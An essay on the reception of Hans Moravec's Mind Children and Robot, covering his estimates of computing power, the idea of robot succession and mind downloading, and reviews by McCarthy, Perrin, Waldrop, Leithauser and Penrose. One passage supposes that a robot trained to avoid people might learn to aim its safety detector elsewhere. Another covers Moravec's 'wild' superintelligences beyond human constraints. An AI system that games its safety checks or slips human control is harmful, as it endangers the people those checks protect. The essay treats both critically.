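# How Hans Moravec's Mind Children (1988) and Robot (1999) Were Reviewed and Debated

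## What the two books claimed, and which reviews survive

Hans Moravec, a roboticist born in Austria in 1948 and raised in Canada, wrote two books about machines replacing human beings. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* in October 1988. Ten years later Oxford University Press published *Robot*, which updates and extends the earlier book. *Robot* is often dated 1999, but it was on sale before then. Moravec's curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, dates it to November 1998, and GBurch1 (1998), a reader posting under that name, summarised it online on 25 November.

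In both books Moravec predicted that robots would match human abilities within about half a century and then surpass them. He expected intelligent machines to replace human beings as the leading form of life, and he did not write about this succession as a disaster. He called the robots "mind children", humanity's descendants through culture instead of genes. In *Robot* (1998) he argued that we will want them to surpass us because they are our children.

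From 1971 to 1980, Moravec worked at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, where the robot in his doctoral research took about five hours to cross a cluttered obstacle course. He then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. At Stanford he disagreed with John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder and one of his two thesis advisers, who thought existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. In the preface to *Robot* (1998), Moravec explains that a robot's camera image has a million points, and that the Stanford computer needed seconds just to touch every point, minutes to find a few patterns, and hours to match two views for depth. Human vision does far more every tenth of a second. He concluded that the field needed more computing power and set out to estimate how much.

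### The retina estimate and the dates

He chose the retina because it is the best understood large piece of the human nervous system and because robot vision programs do a similar job. The calculation appears in full in Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from *Mind Children*. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports on a patch of the image (a spot, a line, a movement) roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions to produce one such report. So:

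1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second.

That was about the power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. To get from the retina to the whole brain Moravec needed a ratio, and he had two. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but it fills 100,000 times the volume, since retinal neurons are unusually small. He took what he called a "compromise factor" of 10,000:

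1 billion × 10,000 = 10 trillion instructions a second.

For *Robot* he kept the retina's figure but changed the ratio. *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a section of the third chapter (Moravec 1998), used volume only. Multiplying by 100,000 gave 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Using the number of neurons instead would have given 1 trillion instructions a second. The choice of measure can therefore change the answer a hundredfold, equivalent to about thirteen years of progress at the rate he assumed in 1988. Moravec seems to have lost track of which measure he had used. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalled that the first estimate had used the neuron count, which does not fit the compromise he described in 1989.

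Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) calls this step a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". He offered two checks on it. The first used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so that much memory would correspond to about 100 million MIPS, his figure for the brain. The second check used chess. In *Power and Presence* (1998) Moravec rated the specialised chips of the chess computer Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and counted the machine's success as support. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a different figure for the brain would have required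 a different fraction, which might have seemed just as plausible.

The second half of the argument concerns the falling price of computing. Moravec plotted the calculating power that a dollar had bought since 1900 and found that it grew a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubled every two. A desktop computer of the late 1980s had about a millionth of the power he thought was needed for human equivalence (the point at which a robot can do what a person can do). At the rate he found, a millionfold gain would take forty years, so he predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that a personal computer would reach human equivalence around 2028.

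By the time of *Robot*, the curve had steepened to a doubling every year, but Moravec's forecast was still forty years. He laid out his own record in the preface. In 1978 he had thought that a crash programme joining millions of microprocessors might succeed in as little as ten years. Later versions of the same essay gave twenty years and a multimillion-dollar machine. *Mind Children* predicted humanlike performance in a $10,000 computer in forty years, and *Robot* predicted it in a $1,000 computer, also in forty. These forecasts concern machines at very different prices, so they do not flatly contradict one another, but the predicted date moved back about ten years between the two books. The summary of *Robot* has machines reaching human levels by 2040 and passing them by 2050, whereas Moravec's article *Rise of the Robots*, in *Scientific American* in December 1999, has them only starting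 to rival human intelligence by 2050.

Moravec argued that artificial intelligence had disappointed for so long, even as computers improved, because budgets had shrunk as fast as computing got cheaper. Researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and the power available to a single program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he put at the level of an insect. On this view, the failures of those decades were weak evidence of what a machine with enough power could do.

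### From lizard to heir

Powerful computers would still need programs, and Moravec used evolution as a guide to how these would develop. Animals evolved the ability to see and move long before any could reason, and he expected robots to gain these abilities in the same order, with engineers taking bigger steps than natural selection could. *Robot* predicts four generations of "universal", or general-purpose, robots, about a decade apart, starting around 2010. The computing figures below are from Moravec in 2000.

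| Generation | Animal it resembles | Computing power | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Does simple chores, but only as its program foresees them |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learns from success and failure on the job |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | Human | About 100 million MIPS | Reasons about what it simulates |

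Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) illustrates the differences between four generations of robots with the example of chopping beef in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot that bangs its elbow will keep banging it until somebody changes the program or moves the robot. A second-generation robot gradually learns to use its other hand. A third-generation robot bangs a simulated elbow on a simulated cabinet many times, then cooks the dish correctly on the first real attempt. A fourth-generation robot combines this simulator with the reasoning programs that the rest of the field will have perfected by then. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec wrote that a person can give such a machine a very general purpose, such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and the machine will work out the steps.

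At that point robots begin to displace people. Moravec regarded this as inevitable, barring a cataclysm, because every advance brings its makers and users wealth or a competitive edge. In the magazine profile *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt reported Moravec's view that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Companies would run entirely without human staff, from the assembly line to management. People would live on a tax on those companies and could be retired from birth.

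In his synopsis of *Robot* (1999), Moravec wrote that people could create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to protect and support humanity for a while. But he wrote that the future belongs to "wild" ones, which are beyond human constraints and spread through space.

In *Robot*, Moravec predicted that robots would displace people first from essential roles and then, perhaps rather quickly, from existence. He thought people ought "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". *Mind Children* had already described a world in which cultural change has swept humanity away and its "own artificial progeny" have replaced it.

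He called this good news because of how he understood heredity. He argued that humans pass on both genes and culture, and that culture already holds more information and changes much faster. Intelligent robots would let culture continue without the biology. Readers who identify with what humanity knows and makes can then see the robots as its children, but the argument gives those who identify with living human bodies and the people in them little reason to identify with culture instead.

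### Downloading and pattern identity

For people who disliked the idea of being left behind, Moravec proposed downloading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer, which most people now call uploading. He used the heading "Transmigration" for it in a 1986 essay and in the 1989 article. Moravec describes the operation as if the reader were the patient. An anaesthetic numbs the skull, but the patient stays fully conscious while a robot surgeon opens it and places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, map the chemistry and record the signals passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer, runs it on a computer beside the table, and adjusts it until its output almost perfectly matches that of the tissue.

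Then the patient gets a push-button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the layer's own signals and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. The patient should notice no difference between pressing the button and releasing it. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the useless tissue and goes on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the abandoned body dies. The surgeon then connects the computer to a new body, with no break in the patient's train of thought.

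A mind in this form can run a thousand times faster, travel as a laser signal, and leave backup copies in case of accidents. It can also exchange memories with other minds. Moravec expected people to end up remembering mostly other people's experiences, so even someone who accepts the offer does not keep a separate self indefinitely.

Moravec had argued in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) that the patient who wakes up after the operation is the same person. He defended pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern of organisation, a process going on in the head and body, and survives if that pattern continues in any material. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." He contrasted this with body identity, the view that a person is the particular stuff a human body is made of, so that a copy is an impostor and the operation kills the patient.

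Moravec accepted what this implies for duplicates. If a machine transmits a person and two copies step out, destroying one immediately kills nobody, in his view, because everything the person might have thought or done is still possible in the other. If both live for a year first, they will have diverged, and destroying one murders a unique human being. *Mind Children* makes this argument on pages 116 to 122, according to John Filiss's essay *Pattern Identity*.

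The retina estimate may be too low for downloading. The 10 or 100 trillion instructions a second are for efficient programs that get the same results as large groups of neurons. That rate allows only about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. It might be enough for a robot with its own kind of mind. It is less clear whether it would be enough for a faithful copy of a particular brain, although the 1986 essay does allow for merging pieces of the simulation into more efficient programs.

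### Six kinds of objection

Each step in this argument draws a different kind of objection, and a reader can reject one step and accept the rest. A *feasibility objection* is the claim that nobody can build machines with human abilities, or at least not by the route Moravec describes. A *timing objection* is the claim that the machines may come, but later than he predicts. Doubts about the retina ratio or the price curve often lead to timing objections.

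A *consciousness objection* is the claim that such machines would not be conscious, or that Moravec assumes without argument that they would be. Much of the dispute concerns strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough for a mind, including consciousness. A *survival objection* is the claim that pattern identity is false and that a patient who undergoes downloading dies during the procedure. The arguments for and against the survival objection grew into a separate literature.

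The remaining two objections are easy to confuse. A *desirability objection* is the claim that succession would be a loss even if everything went as Moravec describes. A *danger objection* is the claim that the machines could harm people or escape control, so that events would not go as he describes. If the robots kept every promise, nobody suffered, and the last human beings died comfortably of old age, a critic who still thought something terrible had happened would be objecting to the desirability of succession. Platt raised a danger objection when he asked Moravec whether robot-run companies, programmed to compete, would hunt for loopholes, steal from one another and cheat on their taxes. Moravec replied that law-abiding companies would suppress the rogues. Platt said the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and added that everything would depend on how people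 designed the machines and the laws controlling them.

Strong language is a poor guide to what a critic objects to. Platt also reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. As reported, Weizenbaum was objecting to the book and its influence, not warning that robots would turn on people.

### The surviving reviews

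Much of the evidence for the books' reception comes from Moravec, who collected reviews on his university web pages. *Book Reviews of Mind Children* lists three, from *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker*, all published between October 1988 and January 1989. *Book Reviews of Robot* lists eighteen, published between autumn 1998 and May 2000 in outlets ranging from trade magazines for booksellers and librarians to *Nature*. The web probably accounts for part of the difference, since Moravec was putting previews of *Robot* online before the book came out.

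The short list omits the best-known hostile review of *Mind Children*, which the mathematician Roger Penrose wrote for The New York Review of Books in 1990. Penrose described one passage as among Moravec's "more horrific". The list also omits the reviewer Poovan Murugesan, whom Platt quotes as accusing Moravec of "irresponsible optimism".

The evidence that Moravec hid his bad reviews is thin, since his page omits favourable ones too. It doesn't include the review in Kirkus Reviews (1988), which called him a "highly knowledgeable and creative talent", or the praise from *The Guardian* and the computer magazine *Byte* that the bookseller Tertulia still quotes. It also omits reviews by Valerie Owen (1989) in the journal *Robotica*, by Terrence Erdt (1989) in *Computers and the Humanities*, and by the science fiction critic Tom Easton (1989). Moravec didn't keep quiet about Penrose, either.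 His curriculum vitae lists an open letter to Penrose from February 1990 and a published version from 1992. His page for *Robot* also includes a mocking piece from Lingua Franca, a magazine about academic life, whose writer pointed out that humans are already machines that can do everything a human can, and that unskilled labour can reproduce them.

Moravec did acknowledge that some readers had been furious. Easton (1999), reviewing *Robot* in *The Reference Library* for the magazine *Analog*, quotes him as saying that among many nice reviews of *Mind Children* "an angry few" had used words like "horrific", "nightmare" and "immoral", and that at least one reviewer "was too irate to publish". Easton had included the same quotation in a nearly identical review in a 1997 email, *Moravec's Mind Age*. He took it from *Mind Age*, a manuscript that Moravec had sent him a couple of years earlier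 and that the publisher Bantam then dropped, and he reused the review when the project reappeared as *Robot*. The remark certainly describes the reception of *Mind Children*, but Easton's review is the only evidence that it appears in the printed *Robot*, and the preface does not contain it.

Of the three angry words, "horrific" matches Penrose. Moravec attached no names to the other two in the lines Easton quotes. "Immoral" suggests that at least one reader disputed that succession was desirable, but that reader's reasons are hard to recover from the lists. Such losses probably tilt the record towards approval, since publishers choose praise when they quote reviews on back covers. They also make any count of objections an unreliable measure of what readers in general thought. Neither list includes a philosophy journal, although consciousness and survival are philosophical questions, so the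 academic side of the debate has to come from sources that Moravec did not collect.

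## The first readers of Mind Children, 1986 to 1989

John McCarthy read *Mind Children* almost two years before it came out. His *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, a computer file dated 31 December 1986, contains a draft letter to Howard Boyer at Harvard University Press, followed by rougher notes on the manuscript. McCarthy advised Boyer to publish, mainly because the book had a large number of ideas that many readers would find interesting. He expected most of them, like him, to find some of the ideas convincing and others not, but he didn't tell Boyer which ones had convinced him.

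McCarthy was not a neutral reader. He had supervised Moravec's dissertation and recommended him to Carnegie Mellon on the strength of it (McCarthy 1980). He wrote that computer scientists had wanted for almost twenty years to make a vehicle find its own way to a goal by television camera, and that Moravec's program was the first to manage it among ordinary objects. But the two men had disagreed at Stanford about whether artificial intelligence lacked computing power or only the right programs, so McCarthy had grounds for attacking a book whose argument depended on the need for computing power.

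Most of McCarthy's complaints were editorial. Moravec had told his life story twice, given too few references and misspelled von Neumann. McCarthy liked the pages on skyhooks, long orbiting cables for lifting cargo into space, but couldn't see what they had to do with the rest. He also found errors in a passage on how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Moravec had written that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n³ steps. That is true of the schoolbook method, but a method that multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight lowers the exponent to about 2.8. McCarthy told Boyer that such mistakes would irritate people without affecting Moravec's main points.

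Two of McCarthy's remarks do concern the argument. In the letter he called the projections of future computer speed "rather well known", and in the notes he called them "rather dull, though not inaccurate". Coming from McCarthy, that is a real concession, but it covers only the growth of computing. To date human equivalence, Moravec also needed the retina estimate and the claim that computing power was what the field lacked, and McCarthy mentioned neither. He neither objected to the timing nor endorsed the forecast of human equivalence by about 2028.

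His other remark was that Moravec had not sufficiently acknowledged his own wishful thinking. In the letter, he applied that phrase to Moravec's ideas for "nanocomputers", machines with parts on the scale of molecules. In the notes, he made the point more broadly and asked for the whole book to be "more frank". This is a mild objection about feasibility, and in the letter it concerns exotic hardware, not thinking machines.

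In his letter, McCarthy did not mention danger or object to the prospect of robots replacing people. The last line of his notes, however, reads "hierarchy, inevitability", next to a page number near the end of the manuscript. He may have meant to question Moravec's claim that the succession could not be stopped, but he did not raise it in the letter. These omissions are weak evidence of what he thought, since he was a publisher's reader, paid to judge whether the book was worth printing.

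### Would the robots take over?

Two reviewers in the autumn of 1988 disagreed about whether Moravec expected robots to take over. The anonymous reviewer for Kirkus Reviews, a trade magazine that covers books before publication, wrote on 15 September that "the robots won't take over". According to this reviewer, Moravec preferred "symbiosis", in which people would act at a distance through robot proxies, wear computer glasses that kept them from getting lost, feel what far-off travellers were feeling, and gain a kind of immortality from robotic copies of their minds.

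Moravec did propose things of this kind, but he also predicted a takeover. In the book, he wrote that when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". The phrase comes from a theory about the origin of life, in which clay crystals served as scaffolding for the first carbon-based molecules, which eventually became able to reproduce without the clay and left it behind. Moravec thought that human biology was now in the same position as the clay. The Kirkus reviewer's sentence is defensible only if "take over" means an uprising, since Moravec described no war between robots and people.

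The publisher may have encouraged the mistake. An index entry for Fred Truck's review in the arts journal *Leonardo* reproduces the book's full description, in which Moravec is said to be not warning of a takeover by robots but inviting readers to imagine a "wonderful postbiological future". A reviewer in a hurry could easily take this to mean that Moravec predicts no takeover. It is a guess that the Kirkus reviewer had seen the description. Apart from a remark about "sci-fi fun and games", the Kirkus notice contains no objections.

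Five weeks later *The Washington Post* ran a review by Noel Perrin, who taught at Dartmouth College and had written the entry on human impacts for an encyclopedia of robotics. In *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, Perrin (1988) summarized the book as a list of claims. Within fifty years robots would do everything people can do, and do it better. They would then do things people can't, and take over the Earth and then the universe. Only "sentimental fools" would try to resist, and they would fail. Perrin guessed that this was the most lurid book Harvard's press had ever published. Ten years later the writer in Lingua Franca was still quoting that line, but without Perrin's "I would guess".

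Perrin's summary is much closer to the book than the one in Kirkus. The fifty years come from Moravec, and so does the prediction that people will benefit from the robots for a while and then fade away like aged parents. The part about the universe is his too. He ended his 1989 adaptation of the book with a civilisation that spreads outward from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind", and speculated that by merging with others like it, it might turn the whole universe into one thinking thing.

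Perrin did sharpen the tone. In the adaptation, Moravec called people who would prefer a genetically engineered superhuman to a robot "human chauvinists", which is rude but milder than Perrin's "sentimental fools". Perrin also used Moravec's remarks on genetic engineering as an argument that people could not resist the robots, but in the adaptation Moravec was considering whether improved human bodies would let people keep up with robots. He thought better bodies would not be enough, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and protein survives only in a narrow range of temperatures.

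Perrin's larger distortion was to leave out downloading. In his account the robots inherit everything and people have no further part, whereas Moravec imagined a synthesis of all the life in the solar system, with human minds transferred into it along with those of dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid. Each review therefore covered about half of the book. Kirkus reported that people might live on in machines but not that machines would replace them, and the *Post* reported only the replacement.

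Perrin called *Mind Children* lurid but warned his readers not to dismiss it. Moravec might look like "yet another mad scientist", he wrote, but the journalist Frederik Schodt had found much the same trend. Perrin was reviewing Schodt's sober book on Japanese robots alongside Moravec's. A manager at Fanuc told Schodt that the company no longer kept anyone on site at night to watch the plant run. The construction firm Kajima had built a machine that did the work of three plasterers. Chip makers were replacing people with robots partly because human bodies shed hair, skin and moisture onto the product.

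Perrin thought these cases supported Moravec's claim that robots were "gaining fast on every human ability". They don't support so broad a claim, because each machine did one job in a place that engineers had arranged for it. Moravec explained in the book why a robot that has to see and move about in unfamiliar surroundings is far harder to build. Perrin conceded that it was "a far cry" from robot plasterers to robots that rule the universe, and based his case instead on the growth of computing. Computers had become a million times more powerful in forty years while human beings had stayed the same, and he suggested that doubt might be harder to keep up after another millionfold gain. That is a reason to hesitate before calling the forecast impossible, but it doesn't explain who would write the programs.

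Perrin raised none of the six objections in his colourful review. He did not dispute whether or when the machines would come, or whether they would think. The takeover he described was Moravec's own forecast, so reporting it does not count as an objection about danger. Perrin did not say whether he would regret the takeover.

### Consciousness taken for granted

M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for the journal *Science* who had written a book about artificial intelligence, reviewed *Mind Children* for *The New York Times* on 1 January 1989. In his review, "The Souls of the New Machines", he enjoyed Moravec's inventions, especially the "robot bush", a robot with a body about a yard long and two arms, which branch into four fingers, then eight smaller ones, and so on down to about a trillion microscopic tips. Such a machine could reach into a living organism and repair it by touch. But Waldrop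 pointed out that science fiction is fun too. Moravec wanted readers to take his future as a realistic forecast, so they could expect him to address whether the technology is possible and whether the future it leads to is desirable.

Waldrop was largely satisfied that what Moravec predicted was possible. He found some of the steps sketchy, but thought Moravec had clearly worked hard on how to get from present robots to future ones. He also thought the early chapters on sensors, grippers and mechanical legs were worth reading for themselves.

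Waldrop's one reservation was about consciousness. He wrote that the whole thesis presumes that advanced robots will be conscious in the way people are, since otherwise they could hardly be "our heirs". Yet Moravec had done little more than call consciousness "emergent" in complex systems. Waldrop himself believed that thought is a form of information processing, but he complained that Moravec had left out the argument.

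Moravec did go slightly further than that by naming a mechanism. He wrote in the book that he saw "the beginnings of awareness" in the simulated worlds where robots would rehearse their tasks, and he believed this awareness would grow into consciousness like a human being's. But Waldrop's criticism still holds, because a robot's ability to predict and avoid a fall down the stairs does not show that it experiences anything, and Moravec presented the step from prediction to experience only as a belief.

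Waldrop's remark about heirs also exposes an ambiguity in Moravec's case. Unconscious machines could carry on human culture, as a library preserves books after its readers have died. If that is enough to make them heirs, they don't need to be conscious, and Moravec didn't need to say much about consciousness. But he also wanted people to feel towards the robots as parents feel towards children, and a parent would probably not be comforted to hear that the information was safe if nobody was there to enjoy it. Waldrop saw that Moravec's reasons for welcoming succession depended on whether the robots would be conscious, which Moravec had barely discussed.

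Eight days later *The New Yorker* published *No Loyalty to DNA*, the poet and novelist Brad Leithauser's long essay on the book. Leithauser (1989) caught Moravec making the same assumption within a few lines. In a passage on the software that would let a robot learn from experience, Moravec said he would call the robot's success messages "pleasure" and its danger messages "pain". He then dropped the quotation marks and wrote about machines that sense pain, or that have a character of their own, as if the words meant the same for a robot as for a person.

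This is easy to check in the 1989 adaptation, where Moravec described the same software without either word. Some messages signal success, such as full batteries, and others signal trouble, such as an imminent collision. After each message, the robot records the time, the place and what it had been doing. A second program watches for similar circumstances and, when they recur, sends a weaker message of the same kind, which may stop the robot before it repeats the mistake. The robot records these warnings too, so it gradually learns to avoid earlier and earlier steps toward the trouble. An owner could also train it by voice. Saying "bad!" a few times to a robot vacuuming an occupied room might teach it to come back later.

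This explanation doesn't require the robot to feel anything, and "trouble" serves the same purpose in it that "pain" did in the book. A defender of Moravec could answer that pain is whatever plays this role, in an animal or a machine. Some philosophers hold that view, but others deny it, and Moravec's punctuation doesn't settle the question. The neutral version also uses some psychological terms. Moravec wrote that if the warnings fail to weaken as they pass back along the chain, the robot may develop a "phobia", and that an unchecked run of success messages could become an "addiction".

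Leithauser thought the slip hid a larger omission. Moravec assumed that the mind is a kind of machine that other machinery can duplicate. Leithauser called this the question of "duplicability", or whether any human activity is permanently closed to machines. He conceded that most experts would probably side with Moravec, but thought it unwise to pass over the liveliest controversy in the field. He referred readers to a collection of essays edited by Stephen Graubard for the scepticism, anger and foreboding that Moravec had left out.

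Leithauser himself then came close to conceding that machines could have inner lives. Moravec had suggested that it might eventually be possible to build machines with 10³⁰ times the power of a human mind, and Leithauser wondered how anyone faced with such a number could deny them a rich inner life, even if it didn't duplicate a human one. Computing power alone can't establish this, because what a machine computes, and how, must matter too. By Moravec's reckoning, the largest supercomputers of 1988 already matched the brain of a mouse in power, but they did not do what a mouse does, let alone show signs of feeling what it feels.

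Waldrop and Leithauser both objected that Moravec assumed robots would have minds. This is a weaker form of the consciousness objection than claiming that they would lack minds, which neither reviewer did, and Waldrop leaned towards thinking they would have them. Leithauser's question about activities closed to machines could have become an objection to feasibility, but he raised it as a debate the book should have covered and did not take the sceptical side.

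### Work, dignity and robot soldiers

Waldrop was more critical when he turned to whether the future Moravec predicted was desirable, and wrote that here Moravec "falters". He did not find the slightest doubt anywhere in the book that people will do whatever they can do. He thought Moravec had very little to offer on how humanlike robots would affect employment. He considered it a more serious failing that Moravec ignored how they would affect people's sense of purpose and dignity: "Apparently we are simply to fade away."

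The adaptation supports him on employment. Moravec listed about a dozen jobs that the first general-purpose robots might do, including light assembly, cooking gourmet meals, weeding lawns, earthmoving and stonework. He was interested in who would write the programs, and suggested that a small firm founded by former cleaning staff might sell one for cleaning bathrooms, but he did not discuss what would happen to the rest of the cleaning staff.

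Moravec returned to the subject in the 1990s in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, where he admitted that others were more alarmed than he was about robots displacing people, and suggested that humanity could "probably arrange for a comfortable retirement". That addresses income but does little for Waldrop's larger worry, since a person can be well fed and still have nothing to do that anybody needs. Moravec's advice to bow out when we can no longer contribute tends to confirm that he pictured humanity's end this way.

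Waldrop allowed that Moravec might be right that such doubts would make no difference in the long run. But Moravec still had to give reasons for thinking succession would be good, because he was urging people to pursue it. On the last page of the book's argument, he wrote that human beings, unlike natural selection, "can choose goals for ourselves", and that he had been arguing for one such goal. The question also matters even if the machines are bound to arrive, because people may still have a say in how soon they arrive, who owns them and what they are for.

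This last point matters most for war, which Waldrop said Moravec mentioned only in passing. Military needs had long been among the main forces driving research on computers and robots, in the United States and abroad. Waldrop therefore thought the first near-human machines would quite likely be robot soldiers and fighter planes, rather than the companions and helpmates Moravec had in mind. Moravec's list of early jobs includes investigating bomb threats for the police but nothing for an army.

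Of these early readers, Waldrop came closest to objecting that robots would be dangerous. His example was robot soldiers, which would harm people, but on the orders of other people. He did not suggest that they might slip out of control or that a war fought with them might prevent the gentle handover Moravec expected. He used the example to show how much Moravec had left out of his account of whether the future was desirable, and most of what he wrote on that question was also about omissions. He called Moravec's long-term vision important and worth serious thought, but regretted that Moravec had come "perilously close" to gee-whiz optimism.

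Moravec's proposal for keeping robots from hurting people is among the lines that Leithauser quoted for their loose use of "pain." A large and dangerous robot could have a detector that sends a pain signal whenever a human being is near. The robot would learn to avoid people and so be less likely to injure them. Leithauser was interested in the vocabulary and did not ask whether the method would work. A robot trained this way learns to avoid whatever sets off its detector, so the method does not protect anyone the detector misses. The robot might also learn to keep the detector from firing by pointing it somewhere else.

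One reason critics generally didn't warn that machines would escape human control may be that Moravec never promised otherwise. He expected the machines to go their own way eventually and hoped readers would be proud of them, so critics who disliked that outcome tended to argue with his values.

### The argument from mortality

In his most original criticism, Leithauser asked what sort of creature downloading would produce, rather than whether the patient would survive it. He described the operation at length, along with a slower alternative in which a computer monitors the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The computer builds a model of the person's thinking and gradually takes over as the brain ages and dies.

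Leithauser suggested that "a deathless human being is not a human being at all". He reasoned that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that our lives would be unrecognisable without it, so on the day man makes himself immortal "he makes himself extinct". Swinburne had written that individual men die but mankind does not. Leithauser observed that Moravec's future would reverse this, since individuals would live forever but the human species would be gone.

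Leithauser's startling conclusion depends heavily on what "human" means. In the biological sense, a mind running on a computer is already no longer human, whether or not it can die. Leithauser evidently meant a way of living that people recognise as their own. In that sense, his conclusion holds only if the prospect of death is essential to living that way, and not merely common to everyone who has done so.

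There are reasons to doubt it. Small children have no real grasp of death, and nobody thinks them less human for it. Many adults have believed they would live for ever in another world, and they have fallen in love, worked and quarrelled much like everyone else. Leithauser could reply that such believers still have to bury their parents and expect to leave their own bodies, so death still shapes their lives whatever they think comes after. That is fair, but it shifts the argument from death itself to parting, ageing and the need to choose between one thing and another, and an immortal might still face some of these.

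Moravec's downloaded minds could still die permanently, though he wrote that this would be "highly unlikely" with enough copies stored in enough places. Somebody restored from a backup would also lose everything that had happened since the last copy. Nor is there any obvious point at which people who lived longer and longer would stop being human. A person who expects to live to 200 is surely still human, and it would be hard to name the age at which one more century makes the difference. Arguments of this form are slippery, since a hill differs from a plain even if nobody can say where the hill ends, but they do make extinction on a particular "day" look like a figure of speech.

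Leithauser's strongest evidence comes from art. When we follow Hamlet as he wonders about death, read *Gilgamesh* or look at a Japanese print of rice harvesters, he argued, we can understand people far from us in time and place because they were as helpless before death as we are. In his view, immortals would lose this connection. They might make extraordinary art of their own, but much of what we now revere "would suffer in translation".

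This seems right for minds that were never mortal, such as the robots. It is less convincing for people who have been downloaded, at least at first, because they would remember having been afraid. Someone who grew up poor can still understand a novel about poverty after becoming rich, although the understanding may fade, and the children of the rich may never have it. Leithauser made only the more modest claim that much would suffer, which still holds and does not depend on the idea of extinction.

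Leithauser did not use the familiar argument that immortality would be dull, but Moravec had an answer to it. He accepted that someone who thinks a thousand times faster, and so has what feels like hours to respond to situations that used to demand an instant reaction, might be incapacitated by boredom. He therefore expected that one of the first changes people made to their own programs would be to delay the onset of boredom. This counters the charge of tedium but strengthens Leithauser's case, because people who can stand to live for ever only after rewriting what bores them are already on the way to becoming something else.

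Moravec would hardly have denied this. He wrote in the book that any mind that hopes for immortality "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside", and he expected the concepts of life, death and identity to lose their present meaning as it adapted. He and Leithauser agreed that nothing much like a present-day human life would remain, but they disagreed about whether that would be a loss. Moravec thought the harm in death was that "hard-earned aspects of our mental existence" are lost with the person who had them, so he would be satisfied if knowledge and memories survived in any combination. Leithauser cared about the kind of life in which people had formed those memories.

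Leithauser is therefore objecting that the procedure is undesirable, not that the patient would fail to survive it. Even if pattern identity is true and the patient who wakes up is the same person who lay down, he might still be right that something worth having is gone. His argument doesn't show that humanity would be extinct, unless human beings are defined as creatures that expect to die. It holds up rather well as a claim about loss, and it exposes a gap in the book, since Moravec counted what people lose by dying but never asked whether they might also lose something by not dying.

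Leithauser ended with a related doubt, wondering what "the human cost" would be of never losing anything. Moravec had imagined a simulator, made from a superdense neutron star, that could model the Earth's surface atom by atom and run time backwards, so that people long dead could live again. By Moravec's account, though, individuals would still lose things, because no mind could hold all of civilisation's knowledge and people would be constantly tempted to replace their own talents with better ones from others.

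For all this, Leithauser liked the book. He called it "a tonic book" and urged readers not to leave it unopened.

### The specialist journals and the quoted praise

Scholarly journals took less notice. Erdt published a four-page review in *Computers and the Humanities* in August 1989. Owen, who ran a management consulting firm in Bletchley, reviewed the book for *Robotica*, a robotics journal from Cambridge University Press. The public records of the two reviews include no abstract, so neither review can be counted for or against any of the six objections. No review of *Mind Children* in *Science*, *Nature*, or an artificial intelligence journal has been found, although one may exist. Waldrop worked for *Science*, but he wrote about the book for a newspaper.

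The publisher advertised *Mind Children* with trimmed quotations from the general press. A bookseller's listing quotes Waldrop's phrase "a comprehensive and highly readable survey of the state of the art in robotics", which he applied only to the early chapters before criticizing the later ones. The listing also quotes Eric Bobinsky of *Byte*, who compared the book to a good novel, and Brian Woolley of *The Guardian*, who called it an intellectual party that nobody should spoil, "no matter how much it may disturb the neighbours".

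Some of the first readers were certainly disturbed. But the angry words that Easton later quoted from Moravec, including "horrific", do not appear in McCarthy's report or in the reviews from Kirkus, the *Post*, the *Times* and *The New Yorker*. The anger must have come from other readers. One of them was Roger Penrose, who reviewed the book in *The New York Review of Books* in 1990.

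## Roger Penrose's review of 1990 and the replies to it

Penrose's review of *Mind Children*, "Matter Over Mind", appeared in The New York Review of Books on 1 February 1990. He had just argued in his own book, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), that no computer of the present kind could think as people do. His main complaint was that Moravec had not made clear which parts of *Mind Children* were established science and which were "wild speculation". He spent the longest attacking the assumption of strong AI, which Moravec had treated as almost a foregone conclusion.

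Waldrop and Leithauser had also complained that Moravec took for granted that the machines would have minds. Penrose went further by setting out the alternatives and working out what each would mean for the succession of humans by machines.

### Three positions on mind and computation

According to strong AI, the right program is enough for consciousness, whether it runs on a brain, an electronic machine or a system of cogs and wheels. Penrose conceded that if this is true, computers will eventually match and then surpass people. Humanity would then have to face something like the future in Moravec's book, though the machines that succeeded it would at least be conscious.

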